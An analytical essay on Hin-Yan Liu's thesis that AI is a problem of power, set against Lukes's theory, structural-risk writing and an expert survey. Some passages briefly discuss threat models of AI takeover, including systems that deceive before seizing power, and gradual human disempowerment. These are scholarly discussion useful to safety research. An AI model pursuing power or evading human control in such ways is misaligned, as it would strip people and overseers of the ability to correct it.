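# Hin-Yan Liu's argument that AI is a problem of power

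## Before 2018: self-driving cars, human rights and Lukes's theory of power

Hin-Yan Liu is a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen who works on the regulation of AI and robotics. In *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argues that AI introduces a different type of power relationship and erodes the existing means of resisting disparities of power. In his view, regulators who deal with AI one harm at a time may therefore be missing the main problem. The article grew out of Liu's earlier papers on self-driving cars and on human rights, and it draws loosely on the political theorist Steven Lukes's account of power.

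### One rule in every car

In the trolley problem, a thought experiment in ethics, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the 2010s the philosopher Patrick Lin and others applied the problem to self-driving cars. Such a car will eventually face a crash it cannot avoid, so its programmers must decide in advance what it should do. Lin uses the term "crash optimisation" for choosing the course likely to do the least harm. In one of his cases, the car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old woman.

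Liu thinks a single crash is the wrong thing to examine. He first made the argument at a conference in 2016, developed it in *Irresponsibilities, Inequalities and Injustice for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) and broadened it the next year. *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) contrasts a driver's decision with a manufacturer's. A human driver who swerves towards the older woman makes one choice and can give socially acceptable reasons for it. A manufacturer that writes the same preference into its software puts it in every car it sells, so older women face a higher risk wherever those cars drive, for as long as the software stays the same. This is structural discrimination, a stable disadvantage to a group that arises from how a system is arranged, whether or not anyone intends it.

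Liu points out that self-driving cars running different code can still converge on the same behaviour, without exchanging any information, if their learning systems have similar goals and are trained on similar roads.

In another of Lin's cases, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the car minimises harm, it hits the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, so the burden can fall on people who have done nothing to deserve it.

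Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in 10,000 unavoidable crashes a car must hit one of two riders, one with a helmet and one without, and that a collision kills 20% of riders with helmets and 40% of those without. If the cars all follow one shared rule, they hit the helmeted rider all 10,000 times. Now suppose 10,000 different human drivers face the same choice. 3,000 steer at the helmeted rider because he will probably live, 2,600 steer at the other rider because he chose to take the risk, and the other 4,400 swerve with no pattern, about half toward each rider.

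| | One shared rule | 10,000 separate drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with helmeted riders | 10,000 | 5,200 |
| Collisions with unhelmeted riders | 0 | 4,800 |
| Deaths among helmeted riders | 2,000 | 1,040 |
| Deaths among unhelmeted riders | 0 | 1,920 |
| All deaths | 2,000 | 2,960 |

The drivers have biases too, but these mostly cancel out. The shared rule saves 960 lives, which is a good reason to prefer it if you look only at the total. But it also nearly doubles the deaths among riders who took precautions. Because the trolley problem treats people as identical and covers only one crash, people who rely on it can see the lives saved but miss the shift of risk onto these riders.

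Much of the argument depends on the right-hand column. In a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal philosopher John Danaher pointed out that Liu assumes today's drivers resolve such dilemmas in very different ways. This assumption is plausible, since experiments find that people's moral intuitions shift from case to case, but it is hard to verify before self-driving cars dominate the roads. If 9,000 of the 10,000 drivers already steered at the helmeted rider, the shared rule would change little. Danaher also expects rival manufacturers to choose different rules, though he doubts that this would restore the variety found among human drivers.

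One remedy is to make the cars choose at random. Danaher suggests it, and Liu lists it among his own proposals but calls it lazy a page later. He argues that the cars will go on coordinating or converging, so the burden will land somewhere else. This criticism is too harsh in the invented example, where a coin toss in every car splits the collisions evenly, 5,000 to each group, and the pattern disappears. But deaths rise to 3,000, which is 1,000 more than under the shared rule, and that seems a more serious objection to randomness than Liu's.

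### Occupants, ranks and roads

The shared rule is one of three types of structural discrimination in Liu's paper. Another concerns the people inside the car. The person at the lever in the original trolley problem has nothing to gain or lose, but the choice in a self-driving car belongs either to the manufacturer, which wants to sell cars, or to the occupant, who wants to live. The question then changes from which course does the least harm to which pedestrian it is safest for the passenger to hit. Lin had already noted that a car that protects its passenger does best to hit the lightest thing in its way, which may well be a child.

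Liu also imagines a deliberate version of the shared rule. A manufacturer issues an "immunity device", a transmitter that makes approaching cars spare whoever carries it. At first only a few people, perhaps great scientists, get one. But the device would be useless if everybody had it, so the makers would have to introduce ranks, and the car would hit whoever ranked lower. Because companies build the cars, Liu expects the ranks to be for sale. He also considers a state that gives out ranks as rewards and lowers them as punishment.

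Liu means this speculative scheme as a warning. It differs from ordinary inequality of protection because a higher rank protects one person only by sending the car towards another, whereas a rich person who hires a bodyguard does not directly push the danger onto a neighbour.

The remaining type is literal structure, meaning roads and cities. Liu's precedent is jaywalking law. In the 1920s the growing car industry pressed for rules that made it an offence to cross the street freely, and pedestrians have never regained that freedom. Self-driving cars may require further restrictions. Copenhagen's driverless metro works well partly because nobody may walk on its tracks, and Liu fears that planners will apply the same logic to streets, where people also gather and protest. Restrictions built into a city tend to last, because a court can strike down a law that bars poor people from a district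 much more easily than it can deal with a road layout that keeps them out.

Liu doubts that discrimination law would recognise any of this. He draws on American constitutional cases, in which plaintiffs have to show an intent to discriminate, and observes that an AI does not intend anything. The point is weaker under British and EU law, which also cover indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Nobody has to prove intent in such cases. An older woman could rely on that, but the motorcyclist and pedestrians could not, because neither wearing a helmet nor being on foot puts someone in a protected group.

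Liu proposes countering all three types with wider public participation in designing the cars, less centralised code, firm legal limits on schemes like the ranking one, and impact assessments before cities rebuild their roads.

### Under the loop

Engineers say that a human is "in the loop" when a machine needs a person's approval to act, and "on the loop" when a person supervises the machine and can step in. In *A New Human Rights Regime to Address Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Liu and Karolina Zawieska, then a robotics researcher in Warsaw, add a lower position. They argue that people are increasingly *under* the loop, meaning that they are subject to a technical system's decisions but neither direct nor supervise it. Users can adjust a product to their taste, which may give them an illusion of control. Designers also lose control as their systems learn and act with more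 autonomy. A pedestrian in front of a self-driving car is a clear example, since she chose neither the car nor the rule it follows.

Liu and Zawieska think human rights law is poorly suited to protecting someone in that position, because people developed it for protection from states. Rights have tended to follow wrongs that people suffered, so on this pattern technological wrongs would have to come before the rights against them. Existing rights, such as freedom of speech and assembly, respond to repression by governments and cover only part of what AI may do. When a company runs the system, a claimant faces two obstacles, because neither the company nor its technology is the kind of defendant that human rights law is meant for.

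The law's method is also a difficulty. It works well when there is an identified victim, an agent of the state and a direct causal line between them, but Liu and Zawieska expect harm from AI to build up mostly from scattered and indirect effects. In the motorcyclist example, the shared rule causes 4,800 more collisions with helmeted riders than the human drivers would, yet no injured rider can show that a human driver would have missed him.

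They propose a further set of human rights, directed against technological power, that would apply whatever the source of the violation. A companion paper by Liu and Zawieska, *From responsible robotics towards a human rights regime*, presents such rights as the counterpart of responsibility. Efforts to make robotics responsible concentrate on the people who design and use the machines, but sometimes none of them is clearly responsible for what a machine does. A right belongs to the person harmed, so it still holds when no one is clearly responsible. Liu and Zawieska want these rights to protect people against harm and also to strengthen them, and they compare these two aims to Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty (freedom from interference) and positive liberty (being one's own master).

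Liu and Zawieska say the new rights would supplement the old ones, in response to the objection that all this could weaken protection against the state, which still has the police and the prisons. They borrow the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents from the psychologist James Reason. In this model, every safeguard has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up, so another layer helps even if it is imperfect. They also argue that leaving the law alone would not preserve the present balance, because existing human rights depend on other limits to state power, and AI erodes those limits even if it only makes the government more powerful.

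The second reply is better. The first depends on the assumption that a new layer does not weaken the old ones, although courts and campaigners have limited time. Neither reply resolves what is probably the hardest problem, that somebody must have the duty that corresponds to a right, and a right against "technology" does not specify who has that duty. Liu and Zawieska concede that how to achieve their goal remains an open question, and Liu later became more doubtful about human rights law in general.

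### Lukes: three dimensions of power, all of them human

Lukes's theory came out of a debate among American political scientists about who really ran American cities. Robert Dahl had studied New Haven by listing decisions and counting whose proposals won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses disputes that never reach a decision. In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2021) accepts their objection and goes further.

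A shop manager who wants the staff to work on Sundays could exercise power in any of Lukes's three dimensions. In the first, the manager wins an open conflict. The staff object, the manager insists, and they work Sundays. In the second, the manager controls the agenda and keeps Sunday work out of staff meetings, though people complain about it among themselves. In the third, the manager's influence has led the staff to see Sunday work as normal, or as a sign of loyalty, so they want nothing else. Lukes considers this the supreme exercise of power because it prevents the conflict from arising at all.

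This kind of power is also the hardest to establish. The staff may simply like Sundays. To call the manager's influence power, Lukes has to claim that without it they would have wanted something closer to their real interests. The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that an analyst who is free to decide what people's "real" interests are can never be proved wrong. Lukes answers that analysts can look at what people do when they see a chance to escape their position. In India, for example, large numbers of Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which preached equality. He takes this as a sign that power lay behind their apparent acceptance of caste, but admits that such evidence is never conclusive.

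Lukes ties power to agents in all three of its dimensions. He writes that power involves human beings, separately or together, who significantly affect others and "could have acted differently". If structures determined everything people did, he argues, there would be no power, because we look for power in order to assign responsibility, and it makes no sense to hold people responsible for what they could not help.

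For Lukes, the agent exercising power can be a company or another group. It can exercise power by doing nothing, and without intending the result. It can even do so without knowing the result, if it could have found out. Lukes gives the example of a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine without knowing the danger. The company exercises power over its customers because it could have run the tests. Lukes thinks cigarette makers exercised no such power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

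By this test, a manufacturer that installs one crash rule in a whole fleet has power over the people its cars may hit, because it can simulate the crashes and see who bears the risk. The case is harder when learning systems from several companies drift towards the same behaviour, because Liu expects this drift to be unforeseeable. The companies would resemble the early cigarette makers, at least until they were warned about the drift.

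The political theorist Clarissa Hayward disagrees with Lukes about where to draw the line between power and structure. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a written exchange, Hayward and Lukes (2012) discuss housing in older American cities. Middle-class white families moved to the suburbs and took their taxes with them, leaving poor and Black residents with bad housing and worse schools. Few of those families meant to harm anyone. But the constraint on the people left behind is man-made and unequal, and society could remove it, so Hayward wants to study it as a relation of power. Lukes prefers to call it structural to the extent that nobody coordinated it. However, he considers officials powerful if they could improve the situation and do not, even if they had no part in causing it, and he does not want them to escape responsibility by "blaming the system".

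Liu's fleet is closer to Hayward's suburbs than to the manager and her shop. Lukes's answer to Hayward shows how his theory could still apply to the fleet. On that answer, a regulator who could order a different rule but leaves the present one in place has power over the pedestrian. The theory cannot accommodate power that belongs to the machine. In a 2025 preface to the book, which Circus Bazaar published, Lukes says that we attribute social and political power to human agents and not to machines or algorithms. Liu and Zawieska, by contrast, write of a power relationship between human beings and their technology that may soon reverse. Lukes would have to describe the person under the loop as subject to the people who built, bought or could have regulated the system. Liu claims only a rough match between his levels of power and Lukes's theory, and the theory cannot support any version of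 his argument in which the AI itself holds the power.

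## The 2018 article: AI as a problem of power

*The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* extends Liu's argument about cars and human rights to AI as a whole. This section reconstructs the article's argument from its abstract and from Liu's citations of it in a 2021 paper on AI and human rights.

1. AI introduces a different type of power relationship, which reaches from everyday decisions to the direction of society and the survival of humanity.
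2. AI also weakens the procedures and institutions through which people resist disparities of power.
3. Most responses to AI deal with one application or one harm at a time.
4. Such responses can succeed on their own terms and still leave both the new power and the weakened checks in place.
5. Regulators should therefore treat the core challenges of AI as problems of power.

Liu calls the first two premises a "two-pronged power challenge". The fourth premise is implicit, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The crash rule for self-driving cars shows how this premise could be true. A regulator that counts deaths would approve the rule because it saves lives overall, but the motorcyclists who bear the risk would still have no say in it. Liu states his conclusion more cautiously than it appears in line 5, writing that the present focus on regulating AI "might be" too specific or might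 miss an important point.

### From a car lease to human extinction

The idea of a different type of power relationship goes back to Liu and Zawieska, who thought the power between people and their technology might soon be reversed. In 2021 Liu described people under the loop as changing from regulators into the regulated. He drew on the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, who studies rules that make unwanted behaviour impossible instead of punishing it. A driver who breaks a speed limit on the way to a hospital can explain herself to a court, but she has no chance to do so if her car cannot go above the limit.

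At the everyday level, Liu is concerned with "mundane" activities in which AI may displace people's decisions. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, describes a car lease that illustrates this concern. When a borrower misses a payment, the lender normally has to start collecting the debt, which is unreliable, and an employee can decide to wait. Under a "smart contract", software disables the car until the payments resume. Lazar points out that a more certain penalty increases the lender's power, just as a harsher one would.

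Small amounts of power can also add up. Lazar imagines someone who can very slightly influence every voter in an evenly divided electorate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ten million people vote and each becomes 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose one of two parties. That party can expect to win by 40,000 votes, although no voter has lost much control over her own choice.

Liu's next level is power over the direction of society, including its rights, values and aspirations, and the way early choices narrow later ones. In 2021 he cited pages 214–17 of the article in a discussion of how values change, close to Danaher's work on the future of human values and the historian Ian Morris's on values among foragers, farmers and users of fossil fuels. He also quoted David Collingridge on the control of technology: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge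 adds that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) presents a thought experiment in which engineers trained AI systems in the 1960s. The systems would have absorbed moral views that many people at the time saw nothing wrong with. If schools and courts had then come to rely on those systems, later generations might have found the views harder to give up.

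The closest thing to an example of Liu's own is China's experiments with social credit, which score people's conduct and reward or penalise them for it. In 2021 he cited reports on these experiments directly after citing pages 209–17 of the article. Social credit belongs to both levels because a score can affect who gets a loan, and people also learn from it what counts as good conduct.

Liu's highest level is power that threatens humanity's existence. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks whether humanity would lose its power if AI systems gained substantial power. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", whereas Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, take it seriously.

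A disabled car is far from human extinction, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not enough to show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Liu's claim about weakened checks could explain why correction fails. His existential level therefore depends on this claim, even though he presents the two as separate prongs.

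### Lukes's dimensions and Liu's levels

Liu says that his three levels map roughly onto Lukes's view of power, but the highest levels match poorly. Lukes's third dimension, the shaping of what people want, is closest to Liu's middle level, power over values and aspirations. Nothing in Lukes corresponds to Liu's existential level. In his preface for Circus Bazaar, Lukes writes that power interests us in social and political life when it is the capacity to secure other people's compliance. A threat of extinction might fit that description, but extinction itself would not, because no one would be left to comply.

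Lukes sorts power by how it works, while Liu sorts it by how much is at stake, so any of Lukes's dimensions can appear at any of Liu's levels. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Winning an open conflict | Keeping an issue off the agenda | Shaping what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday decisions | A lender disables a car over the borrower's protest | The lender offers no way to ask for more time | Borrowers come to see instant penalties as fair |
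| Direction of society | AI companies defeat a bill that would limit them | Legislators only ever hear about proposals that suit the companies | Citizens come to prefer a machine's verdict to a jury's |
| Survival of humanity | A developer releases a dangerous system despite a regulator's objection | The developer hides its test results, so nobody debates the release | The public comes to accept the danger as the price of progress |

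The comparison still has some use. Lukes considers his dimensions inseparable, because people who have to keep quiet about a subject may eventually believe that nobody should discuss it. Liu's levels may be connected similarly. Borrowers who get used to automatic penalties may later accept them from their government.

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, also start from Lukes, but they add a fourth "face" of power to his three. They argue that the older accounts assume human institutions create the conditions for decisions at roughly human speed. AI can forecast likely events and act on the forecast before anyone faces a decision. The system takes in data, predicts, ranks the possible futures by importance, prepares a response and triggers it when certain conditions arise.

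One of their examples is software that ranks the cases in an investigator's queue. If a victim's case stays at the bottom, the investigator may not even know that there was a choice to make. This looks a lot like Lukes's second dimension of power, in which somebody controls the agenda. The victim has not lost an argument, and nobody has changed what she wants. The speed is new, and so is excluding a case without any official having to look at it, but it is less clear that the kind of power is new.

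Tumin and Edelmann locate this power in combinations of people, rules and machines, and say such systems always reflect earlier choices about design and control. Lukes could accept most of that. Their addition, like his scheme, concerns how power works, so it does not help fit into that scheme a level that Liu defines by the size of the threat.

### Feeling inferior to a machine

Liu also argues that AI tends to weaken resistance to power by making people feel inferior and eroding their means of checking power. The feeling matters politically because people who assume that a machine knows better are less likely to challenge it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) observes that people and institutions often treat AI output as reliable even when it is incomplete or made up. Their reliance gives the system influence over what counts as knowledge, whether or not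 that influence is deserved.

Deference is not always a loss, however. A patient has good reason to accept a machine's diagnosis if it is more accurate than her doctor's. Deference is worrying when someone does not appeal against a refusal of benefits because she thinks the computer must be right. If someone's influence led her to think this, her case fits Lukes's third dimension much better than extinction does.

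Liu adds that AI exposes shortcomings in existing institutions that stayed hidden because nothing had tested them in this way. Surveillance is an example. Lazar notes that manual surveillance takes a lot of labour and money, while automated surveillance takes little of either. Privacy therefore used to depend partly on the cost of watching everyone, and a country's weak privacy law could go largely unnoticed for decades until that cost fell.

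In 2021 Liu borrowed a distinction from the legal theorist Scott Veitch, who separates "injury", meaning harm that the law recognises, from "damage", which it does not recognise. Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) applies his account of the law's limits to AI. He argues that these limits normally go unseen and are not accidental. For example, until the 1990s English law let a husband rape his wife without legal consequences, even though almost everyone believed that the country was under the rule of law.

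The example also supports a more hopeful reading, since the law did change. Veitch replies that a comparable change for AI would mean giving up basic elements of modern law, such as property and individual legal personality. This seems too strong, since legislatures have restricted what owners may do with factories and medicines without abolishing property. Liu's more modest claim requires only that AI puts more strain on institutions than they have faced before.

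### Regulation and "technological dazzle"

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give the best support for Liu's complaint that regulation is too specific. They describe an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure because they already have rules for those things. Each analogy brings its own rules, so regulation is scattered across data protection, product safety, competition and national security, without a shared account of who is responsible for what. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sorts systems largely by their use. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that scrutiny therefore tends to come after developers have settled the design, and to focus less on who controls the technology.

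Liu thinks the concept of power would unify such responses. Just Security's *Introduction to Symposium Governing Artificial Intelligence* similarly traces biased algorithms, mass surveillance and the possible fate of humanity to a common concern with "AI power", which it defines as AI's potential to shape people's prospects, options and attitudes. The concept is broad enough to cover all these problems, but one response may not suit them all. A borrower whose car has stopped needs a quick appeal, which would be impossible after extinction. The concept more plausibly unifies the questions to ask, such as who gains power from a system and who can still stop them.

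Liu also hopes that attention to power will protect people from "technological dazzle", which keeps them from seeing the problems clearly. In the car lease example, a debate about the software's accuracy could distract people from whether a lender should be able to disable a car remotely at all.

Liu's existential level may itself dazzle people. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI already affects power relations and policy, and that it creates political lock-in. Following Liu's advice would mean asking who benefits from the story. That is a fair question, although the answer would not show whether the story is true.

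Liu was still making his complaint about regulation in 2023, when he received a grant for a book. The book's summary, in the Carlsberg Foundation's *Why Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), opens with the claim that countries are competing to regulate AI but have forgotten why.

### Whether the power belongs to AI or its owners

If power needs an agent, as Lukes holds, the power in Liu's argument may belong to the people who own and run AI. Lukes cites work by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others, who regard large AI models as a cultural and social technology, comparable to printing or libraries. He adds that the models lack the capacity for independent moral judgement. On this view, the relationship Liu calls a "different type" is an existing type that now involves more advanced tools.

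COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, fits this description. Lazar points out that the chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind it, could influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously nobody could have done that without going through legislatures and courts, so the concentration of power is new, although a human still holds it.

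The best reply is that holding power may take less than Lukes requires. Lazar proposes that a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect her, could do otherwise and is not under the effective control of another agent. The system does not have to be conscious or morally responsible. COMPAS fails the control condition, but a system might meet it if it learned its own behaviour and acted too fast, and on too large a scale, for its operators to control.

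Lazar thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of AI exercising power over users. But he also describes how developers govern users by having these models refuse certain requests, which suggests that much of the power still lies with the developers.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They compare AI with corporations, which the law treats as actors although nobody thinks corporations have minds. A system passes their test if others must organise their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. This test alone is too loose, because a city's traffic lights would pass. They narrow it by adding qualities such as opacity and being hard to remove from an institution, but a system can have these qualities and still do exactly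 what its owner wants.

Liu could concede the whole objection and keep most of his argument. Weakened checks are a problem whoever holds the power, and so are rules that deal with only one harm at a time. He would have to give up the suggestion that AI itself is coming to hold power over people. The concession would also give regulators someone to regulate, since they can fine a company or break it up.

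### When power is wrong

Lazar lists Liu among the scholars who want to shift attention from whether AI is beneficial or fair to the power relations it creates, and then asks what moral lessons follow. Power is everywhere and not necessarily bad. Judges and teachers have power over people, and few would want to abolish either. Calling AI a problem of power leaves open which power is wrong and what would justify it.

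Lazar's own answer begins with a presumption against power. Power over others can limit individual freedom and take decisions about shared life away from the community, and it places people in unequal relations. These objections apply even if the powerful use their position well. To meet them fully, power has to serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and be held by people with the authority to use it. Lazar calls these the "what", "how" and "who" standards.

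He illustrates the last one with COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. To work properly on most smartphones, an app had to use a Bluetooth protocol developed by Apple and Google. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing by health workers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he objects that the public health authorities of democratic countries should have made the choice.

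This example also provides the best defense of Liu's argument. A regulator that looked only for harm might find nothing wrong with the protocol, and so never ask who had the right to decide. Liu's claim about weakened checks also implies its own standard, that power is objectionable when the people subject to it cannot effectively resist it. This is close to Lazar's "how" standard, which calls for ways to understand and contest decisions, and to remove people who persistently misuse their power.

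That standard works well for the lender and for the companies that set a society's direction, but less well at the existential level. If an elected government followed every procedure and still destroyed humanity by mistake, the main objection would be to the result. Liu's concept of power can cover such a case but does not explain what is wrong with it.

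## From 2019: power and structure in accounts of AI risk

Others shared Liu's view that policymakers saw the risks of AI too narrowly. At the time, analysts mostly divided these risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that this division misses a great deal. They add structural risk, which can arise without a malfunction or a malicious user. It comes from how AI changes people's incentives and relations, or from how those incentives and relations shape AI.

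Explanations based on misuse or accident focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The obvious remedies are to punish the person or repair the system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations the risk would stay much the same if one person behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

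Their historical example is the railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. One prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, is that this helped to cause the war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so someone looking only for the two usual categories of risk would have missed the danger.

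Structural risk runs in two directions. In one, AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, a country that only wanted to defend itself might still escalate first in a crisis, for fear of losing its weapons. The resulting war need not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim to know how plausible this is. They also mention that monopolies could form if AI gives large companies a growing advantage.

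In the other direction, existing pressures affect how people build and use AI. Armed forces may knowingly deploy an accident-prone autonomous weapon because their adversaries have one. Within a country, a regulator can sometimes relieve this kind of pressure by holding everybody to the same rule, but countries have no common authority that could do the same for them.

### The Uber crash

In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Commentators first treated the crash as an accident in the technical sense and blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. But investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors.

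Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not call this misuse, and nobody seems to have meant any harm. Anyone looking for a culprit would probably blame the engineers and recommend discipline or an ethics course. The structural explanation starts earlier, with the pressure the engineers felt to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Their replacements would have been under the same pressure. A better remedy might be a liability law that makes the consequences of leaving the brake off worse than those of making a bad impression.

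Liu would also ask who had power over whom. The pedestrian was under the loop. The engineers had power over her, the chief executive had power over them, and public authorities could have insisted on a working brake. If a strict liability law had led Uber to leave the brake on, most of the structural problem would have been removed. But Liu would still see a problem, even if nobody died, because people on the street would have no say in whether a company tests its cars around them.

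### Kinship with Liu's argument

The two arguments are clearly related, and Liu has noticed this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020), Liu, Maas and colleagues cited Liu's paper on structural discrimination by self-driving cars in the same footnote as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. They pointed out that similar structural risks appear in military systems and in cars. Elsewhere, they cited Liu's 2018 article for the claim that AI raises "fundamental questions of power and control across society". Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not mention Liu, and these citations do not show that either framing came from the other.

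Liu's article seems to have had little influence on later work about structural risk. An archived, undated University of Copenhagen page lists eight citations for *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* in Scopus, a database of academic publications. The number has probably grown since. But when researchers at Google DeepMind discussed structural risks in 2025, they cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe but not Liu.

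### A risk with nobody at fault

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-wrote, sets out how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence. It describes four areas of risk: misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural risks. Misalignment is when an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Structural risks are harms that come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no single change to one person's conduct, one system's alignment or one system's safeguards would have prevented.

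Shah and colleagues then set structural risks aside. They argue that each one tends to need its own approach, and that many require new norms or institutions, which are difficult for an AI developer to provide. They expect their technical work to help a little, because governments could require companies to use better alignment techniques. This is a reasonable division of labour for a technical paper, but it leaves most of the work on structural risks to others.

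This strict definition would exclude the Uber crash, because one decision to leave the brake on would have prevented it. It would also exclude Liu's example of a manufacturer that puts one crash rule in all its cars, since the company could change the rule. Of these cases, it would cover only the version in which several companies' cars gradually come to behave the same way. But Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap, so they could still look for structural causes in a crash that they classify as a mistake.

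*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a follow-up to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, had anticipated the difficulty. Structural causes also contribute to accidents and misuse, so a separate category for risks in which they are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Shah and colleagues' test sharpens the boundary but excludes the example that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to explain the idea.

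It also separates structure from power. Lukes attributes power only where someone could have acted differently and made a difference. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a risk is structural only if no single change would have been enough to prevent it, so the more clearly one company has power over the outcome, the less structural the risk is. In a comment on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Shah says that "accident" sounds to him like blame, as when people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A dominant company might therefore benefit from having a risk described as structural.

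Shah and colleagues divide their discussion of the concentration of power between misuse and structural risks. They class as misuse the danger that AI concentrates power in the people who control it, because automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people's help. They class more durable dictatorships and a gradual loss of human control as structural risks. A company that lawfully becomes dominant and means no harm does not fit well in either area.

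### Losing power by no longer being needed

Shah and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) on the gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues think that humanity could lose power without any AI system trying to seize it, because economies, states and cultures would stop needing people. Most accounts of an AI takeover instead involve a system that seizes power, perhaps after a period of deception.

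At present people keep these systems roughly in line with their wishes explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and cooperation. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn money by working and then spend it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public education and political rights to that need. Even terrible regimes have depended on people, which has limited how long they could neglect basic needs.

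AI could end this dependence through ordinary competition. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to rivals whose AI systems decide faster. Workers stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, so employers have more reason to automate. The companies that profit can spend some of the money on influencing governments and public opinion, which makes it harder for politics to slow the process.

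Suppose a government raises $60 billion a year in taxes from workers and $40 billion from company profits. If half the workers strike for a year, it loses $30 billion from the workers and probably much of the other $40 billion, because the companies cannot produce, so it will want to negotiate. Now suppose that AI does most of the work, and that workers provide $5 billion and companies $95 billion. The same strike costs the government $2.5 billion, and the companies carry on as before. Workers still have the same right to strike, but it gives them very little bargaining power.

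Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people may live comfortably on dividends or government payments while making fewer and fewer decisions. In a worse outcome, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, which could end in human extinction.

This explains weakened resistance better than Liu's suggestion that people come to feel inferior to machines, because the strikers in the example lose even if they are as confident as ever. The mechanism also provides some of the steps between everyday decisions and human extinction that are missing from Liu's three levels of power, and no single decision has to look like a threat to humanity.

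There are two good reasons for doubt. The first is that progress in AI may not continue without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume it will. That has been true so far, but a long pause would give institutions time to adapt. The second is that a vote keeps its legal force when the voter loses her job. Norway's government gets much of its income from oil and still answers to its voters. This is only a partial test, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs Norwegians to run the country. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest where people have little protection apart from being useful.

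### What 272 experts expect

Some researchers now include the concentration of power when they rank AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

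For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. "Power centralization" meant that AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful systems, and so increases inequality.

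| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks got more votes, with 26.8%.

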